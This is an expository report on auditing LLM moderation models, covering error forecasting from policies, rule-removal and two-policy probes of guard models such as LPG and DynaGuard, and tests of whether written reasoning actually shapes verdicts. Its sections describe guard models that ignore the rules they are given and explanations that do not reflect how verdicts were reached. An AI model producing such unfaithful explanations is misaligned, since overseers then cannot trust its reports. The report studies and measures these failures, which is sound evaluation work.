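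Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules and 12 examples and asked which bets people would dispute. On a test set in which half the bets had been disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting news reports. The two studies used different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but Hall and Paschal's model had a large record of past disputes to learn from. An auditor facing a new kind of post has no such record of errors and is in much the same position as the models Wen and colleagues tested.

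Applying a policy to cases measures its ambiguity better than rating its clarity does. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) asked raters whether each of 20 university speech policies permitted each of 20 real controversies and, separately, whether it prohibited it. When a language model answered in place of the raters, the resulting ranking of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was did far worse. A rater who answers "no" to both questions has also found a case that the policy doesn't address. The marketplace's auditor could ask several colleagues the same two questions about 20 borderline drug posts.

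The auditor can also run other models on the posts and see where they disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. All five failed to comply on 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and on 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Many of the latter cases involved rules that conflicted or were open to interpretation. But models can also disagree because their training differs, and if they all resolve a flaw in the rules the same way, they won't disagree, as *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes.

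Breaking the policy into yes-or-no questions makes forecasts more specific. *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach at LinkedIn, where a model answers each question separately and fixed logic combines the answers. The marketplace's rule becomes "Is someone offering something for sale or trade?" and "Is it a prescription or illegal drug?", with a violation only if both answers are yes. In "addys, 5 a pop", the price shows that something is for sale, but answering the second question requires knowing what "addys" means, so we can forecast which question the model will get wrong.

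The questions can also help predict false positives. Mullick and colleagues' example hate-speech policy allows "You are of no use to this world" because the sentence, though hateful, doesn't target an inherent trait such as race. An auditor could forecast that a model relying on a general sense of hate speech will flag it.

### Setting up the test

The auditor first freezes the supplied policy, the model version, its thresholds, and the explanations and rules collected from the model. Any correction to the policy has to come before this point. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a labelling project that used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, revised the guidelines, and only then had five people label each item. If the auditor clarifies the policy later and shows the new version only to the labellers, the model will be marked wrong for breaking rules it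 never received.

The auditor next tests one shift at a time, such as slang, to identify what caused any new errors. The auditor pairs each changed post with its original, because if the model misjudges both, the shift didn't cause the error.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the logic of such tests. An explicit statement of how a model should behave is a "contract", and a matched set of inputs can show that the model breaks it. If a change to the input should not affect the label, the model fails when it gives the two versions different verdicts. Pairs in which the label should change are also worth including, because they catch a model that overlooks small but decisive changes. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), annotators made the smallest realistic edits that would firmly reverse a hate-speech label, and annotators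 then checked the results.

People have to label both versions, because rewriting can change what a post means. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people gave the expected label to 88.78% of original texts but only 71.86% of texts that automated attacks had altered to fool a classifier. *HateBench* (2025) found that hateful posts can also stop being hateful to human readers after an attack rewrites them. An auditor who copies the original's label to the rewritten post would count a verdict that fits the new meaning as an error. Labellers should also work without seeing the model's verdicts or the other version of the post.

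The labellers need the full policy too. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. The group with only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15, similar to the 0.20 reached by the group asked for personal opinions. If the marketplace's labellers had only the heading "illegal drugs" to go on, the auditor would be comparing the model's decisions with 20 people's personal opinions about drugs.

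Before anyone runs the model on the changed posts, the forecaster writes down, for each expected error, the correct label, the expected verdict and the reason. The forecaster must not see the human labels, because on a live site nobody will have labelled the new posts yet. It also helps to agree in advance on how many posts the forecaster may flag. The auditor then runs the model, compares its verdicts with the human labels, and scores the forecast.

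### Scoring the forecast

In an invented example, the auditor has 1,000 changed posts and the model misjudges 200 of them. The forecast flagged 300 posts as likely errors, and the model misjudges 100 of those.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the forecast | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision and recall now describe the forecast instead of the model:

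precision = 100 / 300 = 33%

recall = 100 / 200 = 50%

lift = precision / overall error rate = 33% / 20% = 1.67

*Lift* compares the forecast with chance. A random choice of 300 posts would contain about 60 errors, and the 300 posts the forecast flagged contained 100, a lift of 1.67. Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because the forecast is correct on 700 posts, while a forecast that the model never errs would be correct on 800 without identifying any errors.

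An auditor who can label only 300 posts finds 40 more errors by starting with the flagged ones. But the model also misjudges 100 of the 700 unflagged posts, or one in seven, so the auditor can't assume its decisions on those are correct.

The recall of 50% is based on 200 errors, so its 95% interval is about 43 to 57%. With only 20 errors, the interval would be about 28 to 72%. If a model errs on 5% of posts, the auditor would need about 4,000 labelled posts to find 200 errors. These calculations assume that the posts are independent. Ten rewordings of one advertisement provide much less information than ten different advertisements, so the auditor should start from as many originals as possible.

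### A forecaster without the policy

A lift of 1.67 shows that the forecaster beat chance, but it doesn't show that the policy helped. Anyone who knows language models might guess that they make mistakes on odd spellings and rare slang. The auditor therefore needs a second forecaster who sees the same posts and is allowed to flag the same number, but has no access to the policy, explanations or self-stated rules. If this person finds 98 of the 200 errors, the stated policy has added almost nothing to the first forecast.

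Predictors that use very little information can do surprisingly well. Always forecasting refusal predicted the behavior of Mittal's chatbots as well as their stated rules did. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), always guessing the same step correctly identified where an AI agent went wrong in 34.4% of natural failures and 40.5% of planted ones. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. They quickly learned which older models were weak at problems such as those with large primes, though the sample of hard questions was small. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicted errors on idioms and metaphors from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its prompt, before it produced an answer. A moderation model's own confidence score is another simple alternative to its stated policy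 for predicting errors.

Because both forecasters work on the same 200 errors, the auditor can compare them error by error. Suppose the forecaster without the policy catches 85 (also an invented number). Both forecasters catch 70, the forecaster with the policy catches another 30, and the one without it catches another 15. The forecaster with the policy is ahead by 15 errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 28. The stated policy seems to help in this case, but possibly by very little.

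The comparison is fair only if the forecasters differ only in whether they have read the policy. The auditor should assign human forecasters at random, or use the same language model for both forecasts. Either both forecasters or neither should see the verdicts on the original posts. Someone who hasn't read a policy can still guess that it bans drug sales, so reading a policy helps more when its rules are unusual. A result from one policy may therefore not hold for another.

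A third forecaster, given the supplied policy but not the model's explanations or self-stated rules, would show how much the model's own words improve the forecasts. The policy may help by telling the forecaster the right answer, but the model's words must reveal something about the model to help further. Normalized Simulatability Gain, a measure of how much explanations help an observer predict a model, also compares forecasts made with and without the explanations.

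### Disputed labels

The auditor has more reason to worry about human disagreement on difficult posts than on ordinary ones. When two members of Majumdar's team independently labelled Bluesky posts under one written policy, they disagreed on 31 of 1,000 random posts, but on 120 and 163 posts in two sets of 1,000 chosen to lie nearer the policy's boundary. An auditor who samples near the boundary to find more errors will also find more posts that human labellers disagree on.

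Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. The researchers treated the last action in each case as correct and asked language models to reproduce it. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approval and removal. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The best model scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and about 0.51 on disputed ones. The lower score doesn't show that the model broke the rules, because the "correct" answer was whatever the last moderator decided.

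In other Reddit disputes, people had overruled an automated tool. For example, a keyword filter for racism removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here", and a person restored it. The same model scored 0.59 on these disputes. A person correcting a crude filter isn't evidence that the policy is unclear, so the auditor should count only disagreements between people who have read the policy.

Huang distinguishes easy cases, which have clear answers, from hard cases, and gives four conditions that can make a case hard. In one, facts are missing, such as whether "Cheesehead" is meant as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan or as an old insult for a Dutch person. In another, the rule is vague, as when Meta banned "support" or "praise" for dangerous individuals without giving examples of either. In a third, two rules conflict, as they did over the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which showed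 a naked child but was historically important.

Finally, a rule's wording may conflict with its purpose. Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the comment broke the rule as written, but overturned the removal because it went against Facebook's stated values. A model that removed the comment would have applied the rule correctly, and the fault would be in the rule. Huang argues that accuracy stops being a sensible measure in hard cases, where the quality of the reasons and the user's chance to take part matter more. An auditor counting errors would therefore need to count hard cases separately.

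Before setting a post aside as disputed, the auditor should find out why people disagree. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish disagreements caused by labellers misunderstanding the task, by policies that allow several readings, and by differences in values. Better training can fix misunderstandings and better wording can fix ambiguities, but differences in values require a decision about whose view should prevail. A majority vote hides the cause. Many disagreements disappear when annotators review them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators answered several questions about toxic comments and then reviewed their differences. Before the review, they had chosen exactly the same answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

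With five labellers, the auditor can count a verdict as an error only if at least four of them chose the other label after plain mistakes were corrected, and report posts with a three-to-two split separately. Dong and colleagues' formula for disagreement supports this cut-off. Disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of labellers who see a violation, so it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split gives 0.64 and a three-to-two split gives 0.96. The cut-off is still a convention, so the auditor should fix it before running the model.

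*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) instead defines disputed posts as the quarter with the widest spread of ratings. That is reasonable for deciding what a person should review first, but in an error audit it would set aside a quarter of the posts even if everyone read the policy the same way. The model's confidence can't replace human labels for identifying disputed posts either, because it can be highest on the posts that divide people, according to *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026).

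Cao recommends reporting results separately for cases that a policy gap affects and cases that it doesn't. For a forecast, the auditor would report the share of disputed posts, the scores on settled posts, and the scores on all posts with the majority label taken as correct. The two sets of scores can differ a lot. Suppose that in the invented example the auditor had counted the 200 errors against majority labels, and that 150 of the 1,000 posts had a three-to-two split. Suppose also that these 150 posts contain 60 of the errors, 100 of the forecast's flags and 50 of its successes. The forecast then flags 200 of the 850 settled posts and finds 50 of their 140 errors. Its precision falls from 33% to 25%, its recall from 50% to 36%, and its lift from 1.67 to 1.52. Half of its successes were on posts that people disagreed about, which is useful to whoever writes the policy but is only weak evidence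 about the model.

Posts that labellers disagree about can still reveal a fault in the model. If labellers split in the same way over a post and its slang version, but the model flags one and allows the other, neither decision counts as an error. The auditor can still report an inconsistency, because no reading of the policy justifies treating the two differently.

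## Checking that the model applies the policy it was given

Forecasting a model's errors from its written policy makes sense only if the model's verdicts depend on that policy. Correct verdicts on ordinary posts don't show this, because a model that has never seen the policy would also flag most ordinary violations. The auditor has to change the policy, keep the post the same, and check whether the verdict changes as the new policy requires.

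### Three probes

Suppose the marketplace gives its model five numbered rules and a sentence allowing anything the rules don't forbid. Rule 3 bans offers of prescription or illegal drugs. The model flags the post offering 20 leftover Adderall pills at five dollars each and cites rule 3.

For the *removal probe*, the auditor deletes rule 3, keeps the other four, and runs the post again in a fresh conversation. The right verdict is now SAFE. Doing this for many flagged posts gives a flip rate:

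flip rate = (flagged posts that turn SAFE) / (all flagged posts tested)

A model that follows its policy should score close to 100%. The auditor has to check that no remaining rule, such as a ban on "anything unlawful", covers the post. The policy also needs the sentence allowing everything else, because without it a model that still flags the post might be filling a gap in the policy instead of ignoring the policy.

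In the *reordering probe*, the auditor moves rule 3 to the top of the list, then to the bottom. The verdict should stay the same unless the policy gives earlier rules priority over later ones. The auditor should also run the original order twice, since some models give different answers to identical input.

The *two-policy probe* needs a second policy, for example one that bans illegal drugs but lets members sell leftover prescription medicine. The Adderall post violates the marketplace's policy but complies with the second one. The auditor counts the pair of verdicts as correct only if both are right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice, so it gets half of its verdicts right but none of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get a quarter of the pairs right.

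All three probes take little extra work, because once people have labelled the original post, the auditor knows how each change to the policy should affect the label.

### Removal and reordering in practice

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran the removal and reordering probes on models that screen chatbot conversations. These included DynaGuard, a moderation model built to apply rules that the operator writes, and Qwen3-4B, a small general model from Alibaba, tested with its step-by-step reasoning on and off. They ran only the reordering probe on GuardReasoner-3B, a moderation model that reasons in text.

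| Model | Verdicts that turned safe after removal | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Verdicts unchanged by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | – | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate model with the rules in their original order, but the worst on the removal probe. When the violated rule was removed from the list, about two thirds of its verdicts stayed the same. An operator who removed a rule would find the model still enforcing it most of the time, and an auditor who predicted verdicts from the new policy would be wrong just as often.

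When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, all three models in the removal probe nearly stopped flagging, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. DynaGuard apparently needs a list to flag violations, but the list often doesn't have to include the rule that the conversation breaks. The presence of a list may prompt it to flag problems in general, or it may apply a similar rule too broadly. Some of its flags may also be correct, if the labellers missed a second violation.

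The removal rates are hard to compare because the paper doesn't make clear whether they cover all violating cases or only those each model had flagged. They probably cover only the flagged cases. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy, so it must have missed most violations, and those verdicts were already "safe" and couldn't have changed to "safe". If so, Qwen3-4B's 64% describes a small set of cases that were easy for it to recognise, while DynaGuard's 36% covers many more.

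In the reordering probe, DynaGuard lost 7.4 points of accuracy, the most of the four models. Qwen3-4B without reasoning lost only 2.8 points but changed more verdicts. Most of DynaGuard's changes must have been from right to wrong, while Qwen3-4B's largely cancelled out. GuardReasoner changed about a third of its verdicts and became more accurate in the new orders. An auditor should therefore count changed verdicts as well as measure accuracy, because a forecaster can't predict a verdict that depends on a rule's position in the list.

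Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training has eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The probes support the description of DynaGuard's behaviour better than this explanation, because they compare an 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard with a general model half its size, which differs in size as well as training. Li and colleagues also built a competing model, the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG).

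LPG is meant to be fast without ignoring the policy. It reasons in ten internal steps that produce no text, then gives a verdict and lists any broken rules by number. To test it, Li and colleagues altered DynaBench, the benchmark that accompanies DynaGuard, whose examples average about 14 rules each. They shuffled the rules in half of the examples and deleted the broken rules from 30% of the violating ones, which changed the correct label to safe. LPG scored 72.19% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.82%, a difference of two examples out of 543.

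### An audit of LPG

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran the removal probe on LPG itself. Their cases concern regulations such as data protection and banking law, not social-media posts. They gave LPG 200 cases that each broke a rule, along with that rule and four irrelevant ones from other fields. LPG flagged 182 of the cases. The researchers then changed the list of rules in several ways.

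| Change to the list of rules | Correct response | What LPG did |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the broken rule | turn safe | 44.5% turned safe |
| Replace it with a similar rule that permits the case | turn safe | 7.1% turned safe |
| Reorder the rules | no change | 92.5% unchanged |
| Add more irrelevant rules | no change | 2.7% turned safe |

Someone who read the replacement rule and predicted "allowed" would have been wrong on 93% of the flagged cases. But in every version of the list that still contained the broken rule, LPG cited that rule's position correctly 91 to 95% of the time. An auditor who checked only the citations would have concluded that the model was applying its policy almost perfectly.

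The citations were easier to get right than they might seem, because four of the five rules came from other fields. LPG could find the right number by matching topics, without working out what the rule required.

LPG's training may explain why it handled reordered rules but not removed ones. Li and colleagues shuffled the rules for every training example, and the list for a violating example always included the rule it broke. LPG was therefore trained on varied rule orders, but apparently never on an offensive message whose rule was missing. Newer projects train on such cases. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) used reordered rules and policies with altered permissions to train a model that checks records of AI agents' actions. DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1% on their test, compared with 80.1% on DynaBench.

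The replacement probe also has a weakness as a measure of LPG, which probably couldn't do the task at all. Each replacement rule kept the original's words and numbers but swapped two limits, so LPG had to match a case to the right limit and compare two figures. On the full set of cases from which the 200 came, it could barely tell violations from permitted conduct. A model that flags nearly every case will keep flagging when the rule changes, whether it disregards rules in general or just can't apply these ones. The 7.1% is good evidence about LPG on threshold rules, but weaker evidence about how it would treat an insult or an advertisement.

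### Ruling out shortcuts

If a test swaps one policy for another, and one always sounds strict and the other lenient, a model can get every pair right by reacting to the policy's tone without comparing the policy with the post. Sadhu and colleagues prevented this by pairing each of two rules with each of two cases. In one of their examples, a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant account below a certain balance.

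| | Retail account holding $2,500 | Institutional account holding $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | violation | allowed |
| Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | allowed | violation |

Each set pairs two rules with two cases. Every rule and every case appears once with each label, so neither the rule nor the case alone determines the answer. Random guessing gets all four answers right 6.25% of the time. Over 200 sets, LPG solved 1%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which have fixed categories and never receive the rule, solved no more than 0.5%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved none when it had to answer in a single token. When it could reason step by step first, it solved about three quarters of the roughly 40 sets that Sadhu and colleagues tried.

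That last result shows that the task is solvable, but it also raises a doubt about moderation models that answer in one step, such as CoPE and other fast systems. Neither Li nor Sadhu ran the removal probe on CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard. CoPE was trained on posts that appear with different labels under different policies. This closely resembles the two-policy probe, so CoPE could well do better than LPG, which an operator can check in an afternoon.

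A model can score well on existing benchmarks without using the policy it was given. Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple word-counting program, which never saw the rules, could nearly separate the violating conversations in DynaBench's test set from the rest. The pattern was peculiar to the test set, since the same program did little better than chance after learning from DynaBench's training data. The program's AUROC on the test set was 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random violation above a random permitted case, and 0.5 is chance. LPG reached 0.68 with the correct policy, 0.69 with the policy for an unrelated conversation and 0.91 with no policy at all. This was partly because LPG's input had limited room, and a long policy pushed out some of the conversation. Still, an auditor who saw only a high DynaBench score could not conclude that the model had used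 the rules.

### Separating wording, intent and practical help

The studies so far tested chatbot conversations and regulations. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) applied the two-policy idea to comments and social-media posts. They wrote three short policies, each about one aspect of harmful content, and gave them one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The texts came from four public datasets: Civil Comments, X-Sensitive, OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat.

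Since those datasets have one overall label per post, Zhang and colleagues needed new reference labels for each policy. They had GPT-4.1 rate every post from 0 to 10 on a set of six factors they call DECO (Diagnostic Evaluation of Content): sensitive words, harmful themes, the author's support for what the post describes, the author's distance from it, step-by-step instructions and vivid detail. GPT-4.1 didn't see the three policies, so it couldn't choose a label first and adjust its ratings to fit. Fixed formulas then converted the ratings into labels.

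| Policy | A post violates it if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant | sensitive words above 2 |
| Intent | the author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour | harmful themes above 3, support above 3, and support more than 2 points above distance |
| Practical help | it gives methods or details that someone could imitate | harmful themes above 3, and either instructions or vivid detail above 4 |

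One user of the chatbot behind ToxicChat asked, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" Suppose GPT-4.1 gave the question these invented ratings: 9 for harmful themes, 5 for support, and 0 for distance, instructions and vivid detail. The question would violate the intent policy, because harmful themes and support are both rated above 3 and support exceeds distance by 5 points. It would comply with the policy on practical help, because it asks for a method without giving one. Its actual reference labels were the same, but Llama flagged it under both policies.

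Zhang and colleagues scored such pairs in two ways. *Different-label pair accuracy* covers posts where the two policies require opposite verdicts, and *same-label pair accuracy* covers posts where they require the same one. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. The ranges below run from the worst to the best of the four models on intent and practical help.

| Dataset | Both right, labels differ | Both right, labels agree |
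|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 25–31% | 74–99% |
| X-Sensitive | 22–39% | 65–98% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 24–53% | 71–91% |
| ToxicChat | 6–17% | 24–59% |

On ToxicChat, every model did worse than random guessing, which would get 25% of the pairs right. This is probably because the models often gave the same verdict under both policies, so one verdict had to be wrong whenever the labels differed. The problem isn't visible in scores on a single policy. GPT-5.2 was right on 69% of ToxicChat posts under the intent policy and 63% under the practical-help policy, but it was right under both on only 17% of the posts where the two policies' labels differed.

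ToxicChat was also hard when the two policies agreed. Gemini got both verdicts right on 24% of those posts, compared with at least 91% on every other dataset. Failure to tell the policies apart can't explain that low score, so either the models misread many of these requests or the reference labels fit the dataset poorly. The other three datasets give a safer estimate of how often models fail to tell the policies apart. The best result on their posts with different labels was still only 53%.

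### How good the reference labels are

Zhang and colleagues checked their labels by having five annotators with a background in language processing judge 200 posts under each policy, without seeing the ratings or the models' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many posts with different labels. The annotators' majority view matched the reference label for 82% of posts on wording, 84% on intent and 98% on practical help. These figures exclude posts with no clear majority or a majority of "uncertain". Individual annotators agreed with each other in 70%, 71% and 83% of comparisons, respectively.

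If errors on intent and practical help are independent, about 82% of the reference pairs are correct (0.84 × 0.98), so a perfect model would score about 82% on posts with different labels. Wrong labels therefore can't explain most of the gap, unless they are much more common in ToxicChat than in the mixed sample. The formulas don't seem to explain it either, since the four ToxicChat scores ranged from 4 to 14% with stricter cut-offs.

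A more serious problem is that the annotators and the models read different instructions. The models received a few sentences, while the annotators received pages of guidance with worked examples, including the question about killing someone, which was labelled "safe" under practical help. For intent, the models' policy refers to "real-world sensitive behaviours", while the annotators' version specifies illegal, non-consensual, exploitative, abusive or harmful ones. The annotators also learned that a statement of consensual sexual preference is safe, but a model could reasonably flag such a statement under its vaguer policy. Some of the recorded errors may therefore be caused by the policy's wording, and giving the models the annotators' guide would show how many.

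Some of the recorded failures to notice intent are doubtful for a similar reason. One comment complains that multiculturalism "doesn't work" and wishes everyone had "stayed put". It violated the intent policy according to GPT-4.1's ratings, but at least one of the models allowed it. The comment is hostile, but it doesn't plainly encourage the kind of behaviour the policy describes, and Zhang and colleagues call it borderline. Careful human readers might disagree about whether it violates the policy, so allowing it may not be an error.

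### When a policy permits what models usually flag

Models also have trouble applying policies that allow unpleasant language. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 language models the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, each of which permitted everything it didn't forbid. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults. The rules for live chat at a video-game tournament banned insults about gender and a few kinds of hate and discrimination, but allowed other trash talk. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the gaming rules, so nearly half of the texts it flagged under the gaming rules were allowed.

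Dong and colleagues suspect that models flag offensive words even when the written rules permit them. They may be right, but the fall in precision doesn't prove it. Insults were the most common offence in the data, and the gaming rules permit them, so many fewer texts violated those rules. Even a model with the same rate of false alarms under both sets of rules would lose precision, because a smaller share of its flags would be real violations. The two-policy probe would distinguish these explanations because it tests whether a model changes its verdict on the same insult when the rules change. Dong and colleagues have the labels for this comparison, though three language models supplied most of them and may share the bias being studied. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 by 0.03 across six models, which suggests that unclear instructions aren't the only problem.

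Even the strongest models make more errors when a policy contains exceptions. *SafePyramid* asks a model to list every rule that a conversation breaks. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules waived or tightened others, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text. The scoring is strict, because one extra or missing rule makes the whole answer wrong, but the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% still matters to a forecaster because real moderation policies are full of exceptions. Models show the same weakness with images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models judge the same pictures under different policies, and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100 for following the change, while Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6.

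Majumdar and colleagues gave their two models increasingly detailed versions of the policy for Bluesky, and the decision whether to flag a post rarely changed. Most of the changes were between related labels, such as different kinds of adult content. Majumdar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use the extra detail sensibly. It could equally mean that the models would have given the same verdict whatever detail was added. An auditor could test this by adding a detail that ought to reverse the verdict on particular posts and checking whether it does.

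### Which of these errors a reader could have foreseen

Under the wording policy, all four of Zhang's models made many more false positives than false negatives on Civil Comments and ToxicChat, the two datasets for which the paper breaks down the errors. At least one model flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", although the policy says that mild or incidental expressions are safe. Someone relying on the policy alone would have predicted that the model would mark the sentence safe. Knowing that language models tend to overreact to swearing could have helped them predict the flag, but they would still have needed the policy to recognize it as an error.

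Errors about intent were much less predictable. On Civil Comments, the models mostly missed violations of the intent policy. GPT-5.2 caught a third of them and Gemini a quarter. On ToxicChat, three of the four models made more false positives than false negatives under the same policy, while Gemini still mostly missed violations. The policy text was identical in every case, so the forecaster could not have told from it which kind of error to expect. They would have needed earlier verdicts from the same model on the same kind of post.

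None of these studies asked anyone to make forecasts before running the models, so we can only infer how well a person would have done. The results do suggest looking for errors in posts that a rule mentions and permits, because a model that recognises the rule's topic but neglects its terms will flag them. For the marketplace, those are questions about switching medication, news about drug arrests and jokes about needing an Adderall to get through Monday. This forecast treats each written exception in the policy as a list of likely false positives.

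The removal probe can show how far to trust that forecast for each rule. Suppose the auditor deletes the weapons rule and 95 of 100 flagged weapons posts turn SAFE, but deleting the drugs rule changes the verdict on only 40 of 100 flagged drug posts. The auditor can then forecast verdicts on weapons from the text of the rule. For drugs, the better forecast is that the model will flag whatever it classifies as drug dealing, including much that the policy allows. A probe that uses only plainly written posts can't show whether the model will misread slang.

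## Checking that the explanation shapes the verdict

The rule-removal probe tests whether a model's verdict depends on the policy. A model can pass it and still write explanations that have little to do with its verdicts. An auditor who wants to forecast errors from explanations also needs to know how the explanations relate to the verdicts.

### Three ways an explanation can fail

The marketplace's rule bans offers of prescription or illegal drugs and allows discussion of them. These invented cases show three different failures.

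| Failure | Post | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning misstates the policy | "Has anyone switched from Adderall to Ritalin?" | "The policy forbids naming prescription drugs. This post names two." | VIOLATION |
| Verdict contradicts the reasoning | "addys, 5 a pop, hmu" | "'Addys' means Adderall, and there is a price. This is an offer of a prescription drug." | SAFE |
| Reasoning justifies a verdict already reached | "20 Adderall left over, five dollars each" | "The post offers a prescription drug at a stated price, which the policy forbids." | VIOLATION |

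An auditor can catch a misstated policy or a contradiction by reading the explanation, but needs an experiment to detect an explanation that didn't shape the verdict. In the leftover Adderall example, the explanation looks faultless and the verdict is right. But suppose the model settled on VIOLATION as soon as it processed the word "Adderall" and would have flagged the post even without a price. An auditor who relied on the explanation would wrongly predict that the model allows posts that name the drug without selling it.

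### Removing and resampling the reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same data with the same training schedule. One copy learned to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. The data came from GuardReasoner and contains 127,465 examples, each with labels and a written chain of reasoning. Averaged over three training runs, the copy with reasoning reached an F1 of 81.35 and the copy without it 81.42.

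The two copies could be right about different messages, so their equal averages don't show that the reasoning had no effect on the verdicts of the model that wrote it. Na therefore also examined how a reasoning model reaches its verdicts. When the model wrote its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. Na then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to recognise the verdict as the model gives it. The same probe estimated the chance that the content was harmful at about 0.67 near the start of the reasoning, the same as at the verdict. Na concludes that the model reaches its verdict before it reasons.

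A second study by Na, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), tested a version of GuardReasoner that judges images as well as text. Resampling its reasoning changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. The length of the reasoning barely correlated with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03). Na's own model, ResponseGuard, writes no reasoning and scored slightly higher than the reasoning model at detecting harmful replies, with an F1 of 77.31 against 76.56. The reasoning model was better at detecting harmful prompts, with 78.71 against 75.91. Na doesn't treat this as a controlled comparison because the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

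### What stable verdicts can't show

A model's verdict on a post should stay stable across samples whether or not its reasoning matters. Different chains of reasoning may share the content that decides the case. If a model explains the Adderall post ten times, all ten explanations will probably mention the drug and the price, and all ten will lead to VIOLATION. Someone who adds up a bill ten times also gets the same total each time, even though the adding produces the total.

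Na argues that the reasoning almost never overturns the verdict the model would give from the input alone. Testing this also requires comparing that verdict with the one the model gives after reasoning, but resampling only compares verdicts that follow some reasoning. If the reasoning reliably corrected a mistaken initial verdict, the corrected verdicts would agree with one another, and resampling would show no change.

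The probe comes closer, but its earliest reading is taken after the reasoning has begun, when the model may already have written something decisive. A single figure for many inputs can also stay at 0.67 while individual cases move in opposite directions. The correlation with length is similarly ambiguous, because if a model reasons longer about hard cases and the reasoning helps, the effects of the difficulty and the reasoning could cancel out.

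*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison between verdicts reached with and without reasoning. (Its moderation model is separate from Feng and colleagues' model of the same name, which checks AI agents' actions.) The model receives a list of policies and chooses, for each one, whether to reason. Whenever it chose to reason during training, the developers also had it judge the same content under the same policy without reasoning. By the end of training, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these cases and made a right one wrong in about 17%. The two verdicts therefore differed in about 40% of cases, although reasoning raised accuracy by only about six percentage points.

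Some of those differences are due to chance. The model reasoned on cases it had marked as difficult, and if it were guessing on them, reasoning would appear to correct 25% and spoil 25%. A second model's figures are close to that, with 20% corrected and 18% spoiled. The F1 scores are better evidence. On policies the developers labelled hard, reasoning raised the first model's F1 by 7 to 9 points before reinforcement learning, and raised the second model's from 21.8 to 44.9 after reinforcement learning. On easy policies it made little difference.

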